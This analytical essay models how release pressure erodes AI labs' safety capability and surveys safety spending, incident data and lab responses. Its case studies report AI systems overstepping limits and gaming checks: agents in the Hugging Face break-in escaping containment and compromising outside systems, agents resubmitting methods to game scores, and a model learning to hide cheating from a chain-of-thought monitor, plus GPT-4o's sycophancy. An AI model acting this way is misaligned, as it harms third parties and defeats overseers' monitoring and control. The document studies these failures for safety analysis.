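Whether the company recovers depends on how much effort the normal target requires when the shock ends. Just above the tipping point, the company can meet the target and still have enough effort left to build capability faster than it erodes. Just below it, meeting the target takes slightly more effort and the remainder no longer replaces the losses, so capability falls and the target takes even more effort the next month. In an earlier version of the model, Repenning and Henderson (2010), in *Making the Numbers?*, temporarily raised the revenue target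 instead of cutting revenue. The company again recovered from a 25% increase and collapsed after a 30% increase. These percentages depend on the numbers the modellers chose, so they don't show where a real company's limit is.

Managers are unlikely to learn from experience where the tipping point is. A manager who cuts training in one downturn meets the target and earns praise, so they cut deeper in the next. Each success brings the company closer to the tipping point. The simulation is too pessimistic in assuming that managers never change their rule, but real managers might notice the problem only after a long decline.

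Other companies' success can mislead managers too. Rahmandad and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of market volatility and managerial response. In volatile markets, most companies that strongly favoured revenue failed. The survivors had smoother revenue than their cautious competitors, and many had been lucky with demand. An AI lab that releases quickly with few safety staff and has no serious incident may also have been lucky, and its competitors could mistake its record for evidence that safety staff are unnecessary.

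### A model of one lab

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to produce a tipping point in an AI lab. All the numbers below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning in the lab | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Safety capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (releases cause no urgent safety work) | Varies |
| P | Release pace, where 1 is the lab's usual pace | 1 or 1.25 |
| B | Share of all staff time given to safety | 0.3 |
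| h | Share of all staff time that urgent safety work would take at the usual pace if S were 0 | 0.4 |
| a | Capability the lab would build in a quarter if all its staff worked only on prevention | 0.5 |
| d | Share of safety capability that goes stale each quarter | 0.1 |

Urgent work includes patching jailbreaks, investigating incidents and fixing problems that tests find just before a launch. It grows with the number of releases and shrinks as safety capability improves. Safety staff do this work first, and prevention gets the time that is left:

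prevention time x = B − hP(1 − S), but never below zero

change in S per quarter = ax − dS

If a lab has S = 0.6 and spends 30% of all staff time on safety, urgent work at the usual pace uses 0.4 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16% of staff time. That leaves 14% for prevention, which adds 0.07 to S each quarter. The lab loses 0.06 as old safeguards go stale, so S rises by 0.01. If the lab releases 25% faster with the same safety budget, urgent work takes 20% of staff time and prevention gets 10%. Prevention then adds only 0.05 and the lab still loses 0.06, so S falls by 0.01.

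Setting the quarterly change to zero and solving for S gives the tipping point:

tipping point = a(hP − B) ÷ (ahP − d)

The tipping point is a safeguard level of 0.5 at the usual pace and 0.667 at the faster one. A lab at 0.6 is therefore above the tipping point until it speeds up. If the pace drops below 0.75, the budget covers all urgent work even in a lab with no safeguards, and the lab recovers from any starting level.

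Suppose the lab at 0.6 speeds up temporarily, perhaps to catch up with a competitor. After six quarters at the faster pace, S has fallen to about 0.512. If the lab then returns to its usual pace, S recovers but takes 22 quarters to get back to 0.6. If it instead stays at the faster pace for a seventh quarter, S falls to about 0.489, which is below the tipping point for the usual pace, so returning to that pace no longer stops the decline. The extra quarter prevents recovery, as the slightly larger shock did in the company model.

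Real labs would differ from the model in several ways. The model treats every hour of prevention as equally productive, so S rises to 1 above the tipping point, but in practice the last problems are probably the hardest to prevent. The model also keeps the budget fixed, although an incident might lead managers to raise it. Finally, faster releases probably make old safeguards become outdated sooner. If a 25% faster pace also raised d by 25%, to 0.125, the tipping point would be 0.8 instead of 0.667.

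Outsiders can observe only some of these quantities. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, put the time between Anthropic's model releases at a month or two and noted that outside testers got only days. These figures give a rough idea of P. Estimating h would require a lab's own records of how its safety staff spend their time, and outsiders know little more about the actual budgets.

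### Whether AI labour changes the result

The model counts staff time, but AI systems can now do part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. For all ten kinds, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had not seen.

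Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. In all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts.

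In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. A lab can therefore use one model to do some of the safety work on its stronger successor.

In the one-lab model, these results correspond to a higher value of a, which means each hour of staff time builds more protection. If a doubles to 1, the tipping point at the faster release pace drops from 0.667 to 0.5, and the lab at 0.6 gains 0.04 per quarter instead of losing 0.01.

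But AI progress can also raise d. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic said the model had saturated all of the company's current cybersecurity tests, scoring about 100% on one. Anthropic could no longer use these tests to track progress or learn much about future models. The system card for Opus 4.8 included some cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had not used in a system card before. A lab in this position has to keep building tests just to know as much about each new model as it knew about the last.

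The tipping point depends on a and d only through their ratio. If AI labour doubles a while more capable models double d, the tipping point at the faster pace is still 0.667, but the lab at 0.6 loses 0.02 a quarter, twice as much as before. If only d doubles, safeguards weaken even at a lab where they start out perfect.

AI labour could also speed up releases. Suppose it doubles a and also doubles the release pace from 1.25 to 2.5. Urgent work at S = 0.6 would then take 40% of staff time, which is more than the safety budget. Prevention time would fall to zero, so the higher a would make no difference. For the higher a to help, AI systems would also have to take over much of the urgent work, which would lower h.

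Anthropic's staff relied extensively on Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation and to fix problems "under time pressure". The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. It did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. More generally, AI labour may free up a lab's time but make S look higher than it is.

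This danger is greatest for failures that are hard to measure. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. They could detect it partly because fixed tests defined success. According to their summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people struggle to judge, because the errors may go unnoticed.

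Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to take longer to study. Some may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so researchers could not try hundreds of fixes at half an hour each. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability. In the one-lab model, *a* would then rise more slowly than *d*, and the tipping point would move up even as safety research became faster and cheaper.

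## What is known about safety spending and incident rates

The one-lab model depends on the share of staff time that goes to safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, surveyed the companies for a related figure, the number of full-time technical staff who worked mainly on safety. Five companies answered the survey, but only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". That number can't be converted to a share without knowing how many technical staff Z.ai has in total.

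### Staff and money

The survey asked companies to separate immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks, from longer-term research, such as studying how a model might come to deceive its developers. Z.ai's staff work on product safety. OpenAI listed eight subjects, including interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no team sizes.

Public figures on safety staffing at OpenAI are rare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, told *Fortune* that August that about 30 people had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that departures had left about 16. His figure covers only staff who studied the long-term dangers of AI that matches human abilities, so it would not reflect any hiring to deal with misuse of ChatGPT.

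Safety investment also includes calendar time. The survey asked for the longest continuous access an outside tester had to a model before release. Both companies that answered chose "more than two weeks" rather than the next option, "more than three weeks".

Most of the published figures for safety spending are grants to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute lists $7.5 million that OpenAI committed in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, and a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5–15 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, plans to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but this covers health and curing disease as well as "AI resilience", so it is not a safety budget. None of these figures includes what a lab spends on its own safety teams, which is probably the largest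 part of safety spending.

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose much more about its finances. American accounting rules require it to report its research and development costs, but not to separate safety research from the rest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty sets no minimum for safety spending.

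*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), lists ten main takeaways from the filing, none of which is a figure for safety spending. By his account, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Outsiders can't tell whether 1% or 10% of that computing goes to safety research, but 1% would be worth $8 billion, about a thousand times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project.

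Mowshowitz also thinks that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company has reason to play down such costs to investors and to emphasise them to legislators or safety researchers it hopes to hire. Even a published figure for safety spending would therefore need a fixed definition before anyone could compare it with another lab's.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the most specific promise about computing power. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team and said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. The promise covered only that research problem, not filters, tests before release or protection against misuse.

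In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still devote the full amount of computing power to the same problem. It has not published the figures that would let outsiders check.

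Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, safety's share of its computing power would have shrunk, because the promise applied only to computing power secured by July 2023 and labs have added a great deal since. If a lab sets aside 20 of its 100 units of computing power and has 1,000 units four years later, the share set aside falls from 20% to 2%. A promise of 20% of all future computing power would have kept the share at 20%.

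### Published research

Research papers are easier to count, and the Future of Life Institute counts them for all nine companies. Its list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, such as research on interpretability, supervising capable models and testing for dangerous capabilities. It excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations, and the documents that labs publish with each model.

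| Safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other four companies, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, have no papers on the list. The gap between them and the top three is too large to be explained by how the papers were counted. Small changes from year to year are weaker evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025 and the Institute's staff extended it, so some later changes may come from different judgements about which papers qualify.

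The table also doesn't show what share of research concerned safety. If Anthropic tripled its other research between 2023 and 2025, its safety papers would have kept roughly the same share of the total. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of all AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, using a broader definition that was not limited to extreme risks.

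Labs don't publish all of their safety work. The experts credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, although it has no papers on the list. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A lab that moved ten researchers from writing papers to securing its servers might become safer but rank lower in the table.

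Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A low grade can mean poor safety practices or poor disclosure, because most of the evidence was public and the Institute could not verify companies' claims independently. Reviewers also decided for themselves how to weight the evidence.

### Three incident counts from two sources

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. This definition is wider than the OECD's because it includes near harm. Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already listed. The editors do not have to establish that AI caused the harm.

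The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects news articles, uses language models to pick out those that describe an incident or a hazard, and groups articles about the same event. It is faster than human editors, but it can misclassify commentary as a new event or count one event twice.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that work on responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment. It takes its yearly incident counts from the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Citing the database alongside the report therefore adds no independent evidence. The OECD monitor records several hundred events a month, roughly as many as the database records in a year. A gap this large must come mostly from differences in their methods.

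Researchers can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list includes 40% of the incidents on the first. If it also includes 40% of all incidents, there are 200 in total, and 60 are on neither list. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease go unrecorded. But it assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Both AI lists depend on the news, so they tend to include and miss the same events, and the method would give too low an estimate.

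### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose people have 200 million conversations with a lab's models in one year, and the lab records 40 incidents. The next year, conversations triple to 600 million and recorded incidents double to 80. The rate of recorded incidents falls by a third, from 0.20 to 0.13 per million conversations.

If the lab released four models in the first year and six in the second, incidents per release rose from 10 to 13.3, an increase of one third. Both calculations are correct. Incidents per conversation is the better measure for harms that can occur whenever someone uses a chatbot, such as dangerous medical advice. Incidents per release may be better for harms that come from a new capability. Neither works well for AI agents, because a five-hour task with access to a company's servers creates more opportunities for harm than a question about a recipe, though each may count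 as one conversation.

Nor does either rate take account of incidents that nobody records:

recorded incidents = use × harm per use × share of harmful events that get recorded

In the example, the lab knows its recorded incidents and its use, but not the other two quantities, so its published numbers are consistent with either a fall or a rise in harm per conversation. If it recorded 10% of harmful events in the first year and 20% in the second, there were 400 events in each year, and harm per conversation fell by two thirds. If it recorded 20% in the first year and 10% in the second, events rose from 200 to 800, and harm per conversation rose by a third.

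Public data don't even provide a good measure of use. One substitute is revenue, which for Anthropic reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz. At that pace, it would more than quadruple in a year. If AI use as a whole grew anywhere near as fast, a 55% rise in recorded incidents would mean a steep fall in incidents per use. But revenue also changes when prices change or customers switch from a competitor, and it leaves out people who use AI for free. The incident rate has probably fallen, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

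The average incident rate could also fall while the danger grows. If millions of people start using AI to tidy up their emails, harm per use can go down even if agents are causing more serious accidents than before. A useful rate therefore has to separate incidents by severity and by type of use.

### How detection and attention raise counts

Anthropic's Mythos model shows how much a better detector can raise the number of known problems. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser that the software's makers didn't know about. The flaws already existed, but the number of known flaws jumped because finding them had become cheap, in some cases less than $50 per run.

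AI labs can expect the same when they install better monitoring. OpenAI told the Institute that it uses one of its most capable models to review its internal coding agents' work and reasoning, and to alert the company to actions that may break its rules. A lab that switches on such a system will probably log more rule-breaking in the first month than in the month before, even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed. If managers judge the safety team by the number of alerts, the team has a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

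Press attention has a similar effect on databases that rely on news. After one family sues over a suicide that followed long conversations with a chatbot, journalists look for other cases, and other families may recognise their own experience and contact a lawyer. The Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies have multiplied. More deaths and greater awareness may both have contributed to the increase. Lawsuits also take time to prepare, so a case that enters a database in 2026 may concern a product that the company has since changed.

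Fading media attention can also lower incident counts. The first case of a chatbot inventing a legal precedent made headlines, but later cases may not, so a news-based count can level off while the harm continues to grow. Harms without an obvious victim or date, such as a gradual decline in people's ability to think for themselves, may never enter a database.

### Who has a reason to report

People are less likely to report an incident if the report can hurt them. Marais and Leveson give an example from American aviation. When the Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots who reported near-collisions immunity from prosecution, the number of reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, reports fell by a factor of six, to half the original number.

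Marais and Leveson take these figures from another source and give no yearly counts, so they can't rule out that the number of near-collisions changed too. But it is hard to see why near-collisions would triple when the legal rule changed and then fall when it changed back, so most of the change was probably in what pilots chose to report. A regulator who looked only at the number of reports would have concluded that immunity made flying more dangerous and that withdrawing it solved the problem.

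American aviation separates reporting from punishment. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to discipline them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

Employees of AI labs have less protection. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism. Labs also take a risk when they report, since a detailed public account of an incident gives plaintiffs, journalists and the people who grade labs more to use against them. If only one lab reports its incidents fully, it will look like the most dangerous lab.

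### What mandatory reporting has produced

Laws can reduce this disadvantage by requiring all labs to report. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls it far weaker than a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to regulators, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply.

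| Rules | What developers have to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that leads to death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
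| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| China, Interim Measures of 2023 | Unlawful AI-generated content and misuse by users | No fixed number of days |

These definitions overlap so little that adding the reports together would make no sense. Banned political content from a chatbot could count as an incident in China and nowhere else. California's threshold is high because three of its four categories require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth, deception by the model, excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. An event like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would have to fit that fourth category to be reportable.

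Incident reporting laws have not yet given the public a series of figures. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary each year from January 2027, but it will be anonymised, so no one will be able to use it to compare labs. Developers in the EU report to the AI Office, which does not have to publish a count. California's figures cannot show a trend until the second year, and even then a rise may only mean that labs have learned what they have to report.

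So far, the laws have mainly led labs to publish documents. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. These frameworks describe what a lab intends to do, so they provide little evidence of how often something goes wrong.

The laws also largely omit near misses. The Institute asked companies whether a written policy required them to notify an outside authority if tests showed that a model's risk was unacceptable, even if they never released it. OpenAI answered that it had no such policy. Google DeepMind answered that it aims to share relevant information with governments where a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A lab could therefore find that a model is extremely dangerous and decide not to release it without the case appearing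 in any incident count, although other labs might learn more from that case than from many chatbot errors.

### Which links the data can test

News-based counts are well suited to studying one link in the outside-pressure loop, because legislators and customers react to the incidents they hear about, and these databases record those incidents. Even without knowing the true rate of harm, researchers could test whether a surge in recorded incidents comes before new bills or lost customers.

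Researchers can test how labs react to incidents case by case. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had rolled back an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model flattered users too much, and both the problem and the response are on record with dates. Published data show what a lab changed in its products, but rarely show whether it moved staff or computing power to safety afterwards.

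No public data can test whether more safety spending leads to fewer incidents, partly because data on safety budgets is missing. Better disclosure alone would not solve this, because labs with more dangerous products have a reason to spend more on safety. Suppose one lab would have 100 incidents a year without any safety work, and it spends $50 million to prevent 50 of them. Another would have 20, and it spends $10 million to prevent 10. Both labs prevent one incident per million dollars, but the first spends five times as much and still has five times as many incidents. A simple comparison would therefore make safety spending appear to cause incidents. A lab that raises its safety budget after a bad year creates the same misleading pattern over time.

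To get around this, researchers would need differences in safety work that are unrelated to how dangerous a product is. A legal threshold can create such differences. For example, SB 53 places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below that threshold. But so few companies build the most capable models that hardly any will be near it.

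Labs could run a better test themselves by giving a new safeguard to a random half of their users first and looking for incidents in the same way in both halves. The difference between the halves would show how many incidents the safeguard prevented. This works for common harms, such as bad medical advice. It can't measure protection against a catastrophe that might happen once in ten years, or against an agent that escapes from the lab before any user has access to it.

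## How labs respond to incidents

An incident can make a lab safer by prompting it to invest in safety, but each step in this balancing loop takes time.

### Delays between an incident and its remedy

| Step | What has to happen | What delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the problem and connects it to the model | Users may not complain for weeks, and nobody may read the logs of what an agent did |
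| Diagnosis | Engineers find out why it happened | A model's behaviour comes from its training, so engineers can't simply look for a faulty line of code |
| Spending | Managers move people, money or computing power to safety | Staff are busy with the next release, and new staff take months to hire and train |
| New safeguards | Engineers build, test and install a remedy | Some remedies have to wait until the lab trains its next model |
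| Fewer incidents | The remedy prevents harm, and the lab can tell | Serious incidents are rare, so the lab needs a long record to see a change |

The longest delay in responding to an incident can be the last one, finding out whether a new safeguard works. A lab that averages one serious incident a year has a 37% chance of a year without any, even if it changes nothing. If a new safeguard halves the rate, that chance rises only to 61%, so one quiet year is weak evidence that the safeguard works. Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that much of the apparent conflict between safety and performance arises because organisations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly, over the long term.

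Managers who pay for a safety programme now but see no results may lower its goals. Marais and Leveson describe a less obvious way to do this, which is to keep the goal but repeatedly postpone the deadline.

Delays can also make attention to safety rise and fall in cycles. Suppose an invented lab's safeguards have a strength from 0 to 100, and its attention to safety ranges from 0 to 100%. A tenth of the safeguards go stale each quarter, and new ones take time to enter service:

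safeguards next quarter = 0.9 × safeguards this quarter + 20 × attention two quarters ago

Whenever the strength is below 40, the lab has a serious incident and attention jumps to 100%. Attention falls by a fifth in every quarter without a serious incident. The lab starts at 39, with no new safeguards on the way.

| Quarter | Attention | Safeguards | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 39 | Yes |
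| 1 | 100% | 35 | Yes |
| 2 | 100% | 32 | Yes |
| 5 | 51% | 77 | No |
| 8 | 26% | 91 | No |
| 14 | 7% | 70 | No |
| 20 | 2% | 43 | No |
| 21 | 100% | 39 | Yes |

The lab responds fully to the first incident but has two more before any new safeguards take effect. The safeguards are strongest in quarter 8, when attention has fallen by about 75%. They then weaken for three years without an incident. If attention strengthened the safeguards after one quarter instead of three, the lab would have one incident every 16 quarters instead of three every 21.

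A lab that always gave safety 25% of its full attention would do better still. Its safeguards would settle at 50, and it would never have a serious incident. It would also give safety less attention on average than the first lab, which averages 33% over the cycle. Much of what the first lab builds in a hurry is out of date before it is needed. The first lab does worse even though it responds to every incident as strongly as it can. Real incidents depend partly on chance and would be less regular than this.

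*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* simulates a similar cycle in more detail. In that model, how long the organisation takes to respond to one serious error significantly affects how well it learns in later cycles.

### What rocket launches and drug companies show

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those with no failures on record, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business.

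After a year, organisations also retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If they kept forgetting at the same rates, they would take about six years to lose half of what they had learned from a failure, and less than eight months to lose half of what they had learned from a success. Madsen and Desai inferred these losses from how quickly past launches stopped being useful for predicting the results of later ones, and did not test what anyone knew.

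Failures had to be large for organizations to learn from them. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated little. A few months later, foam struck *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. This time investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai advised leaders to study near misses and small failures instead of waiting for major ones, and warned against responding to failure by firing people, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

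AI labs may find it harder to learn from incidents than launch organisations do. About 9% of the launches failed, usually in full view, so engineers had many failures to study. An AI agent may break a rule without anyone noticing, and a lesson about one model may not apply to its successor. The launch record may also overstate how well rocket builders learned, because those that gave up after a failure had no later launches to count.

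Organisations may keep technical knowledge from a failure while giving safety less attention. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory of this from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies. In their account, a serious error makes an organisation focus more on safety and less on other goals, such as innovation. As the memory of the error fades, the organisation returns to those other goals, which leads to new errors.

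The study covered 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get one approved and having to add a prominent new warning to its label. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), after such an error companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. These changes faded over time. The researchers suggest several reasons, including staff turnover, new leaders, pressure from investors and long periods without errors.

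Patents and articles measure a company's priorities only indirectly. A company that withdraws a profitable drug may apply for fewer patents because it has less money, and regulators may require some of the extra tests. If so, there would still be a cycle, but it would depend less on what managers remember. AI labs publish no equivalent data on how they shift staff and computing power after an incident.

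Visible changes made after an accident can fail to last, as NASA's response to the *Challenger* accident shows. The agency created a new safety office led by an associate administrator. Marais and Leveson report that many of the old weaknesses in its safety programme were evident again after the loss of *Columbia*, 17 years later.

### Remedies that fail

Forgetting is only one reason a response can fail. Marais and Leveson, who later expanded their set of safety archetypes with Joseph Saleh, describe several others. The AI examples below are interpretations and do not come from these researchers.

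In one archetype, an organisation treats a symptom and leaves the underlying cause in place. If an aircraft's rudder fails because of poor maintenance, the airline may rewrite the maintenance procedure. But the mechanics may have done poor work because managers wanted them to service more aircraft. The new procedure makes another rudder failure less likely, which reduces the pressure to look further. The next failure then occurs in a different part. Marais and Leveson cite research on nuclear plants in which investigation teams mostly identified causes with easy solutions that powerful people would accept.

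In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation, and it promised stricter reviews of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed its own update, which it said had activated unsuitable instructions. The review introduced in May addressed who could change the instructions, but a deeper problem may have been that xAI did not test well enough how a change would affect Grok's replies.

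In another archetype, the remedy has side effects that make the problem worse. Managers at a plant with frequent breakdowns may write more detailed procedures and supervise mechanics more closely. Skilled mechanics feel distrusted and leave, or follow the procedures even when the procedures are wrong. More equipment breaks down, so managers write more procedures.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat. A second model checked the first model's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, for plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised the first model for such plans, it learned to cheat without writing them down, which made the monitor less useful. A lab that responds to an incident by training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning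 could therefore lose a way of detecting the next incident.

Success can also reduce alertness. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with a pressure-relief valve and a backup valve. An operator sent a command to open the first valve, and the indicator lights came on, but they showed only that the valve had power. The valve had stayed shut. The operator saw no need for the backup, and the system exploded. Engineers had not examined the wiring closely because they were confident that the backup would protect against design errors.

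A lab could become overconfident in the same way about a good automated monitor. If the monitor stops nearly every dangerous action, the people who review its alerts rarely see a real one, and engineers may put less effort into other safeguards. Marais and Leveson recommend adding new kinds of protection instead of perfecting a single one. Airport screeners also rarely see a real threat, so airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. A lab could similarly test its reviewers with staged attacks.

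### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon shared examples of it praising terrible ideas and encouraging angry or impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, April 27, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI described these events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week after the release.

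OpenAI rolled back the update and also examined what had gone wrong. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened another one that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. However, OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one specifically for flattery, the other tests looked good, and users who tried the update liked it. The company released it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

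The change to the instructions treated a symptom and the rollback removed the faulty version, but neither would have stopped OpenAI from making the same mistake with its next update. To prevent a repeat, the company said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when other results were good.

OpenAI also responded by changing how it trained its models. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, just over three months after the incident. According to the model's system card, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On prompts designed to invite flattery, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5.

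Users still liked an agreeable chatbot after the incident. Many complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It also made GPT-5 warmer and said that internal tests found no increase in sycophancy. The restored GPT-4o was not the April version, and customers can have good reasons to prefer a friendly tone. But four months after the incident, the commercial pressure that had contributed to it was again affecting OpenAI's decisions.

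OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company learns about safety "from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". The GPT-4o case partly supports this approach, since millions of users exposed the problem within days and the company quickly reversed the update. But OpenAI could have learned the same thing before the release from its testers' doubts. Learning by deployment is also much riskier when restoring an old version can't undo the harm.

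### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 incident happened before any release, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that many agents had communicated with one another despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

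The incident had at least two causes. OpenAI's containment was too weak, and its agents were willing to break out of it to reach a goal. Stronger containment deals with the first cause but only limits the damage from the second.

OpenAI announced measures against both on August 18, about a month after the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* outlined work on alignment, chain-of-thought monitoring and securing the company's research environments. Early evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. This gave the company another reason to act, so its response may have been stronger than the incident alone would have prompted.

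Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, much as the drug companies did when they applied for fewer patents and tested more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

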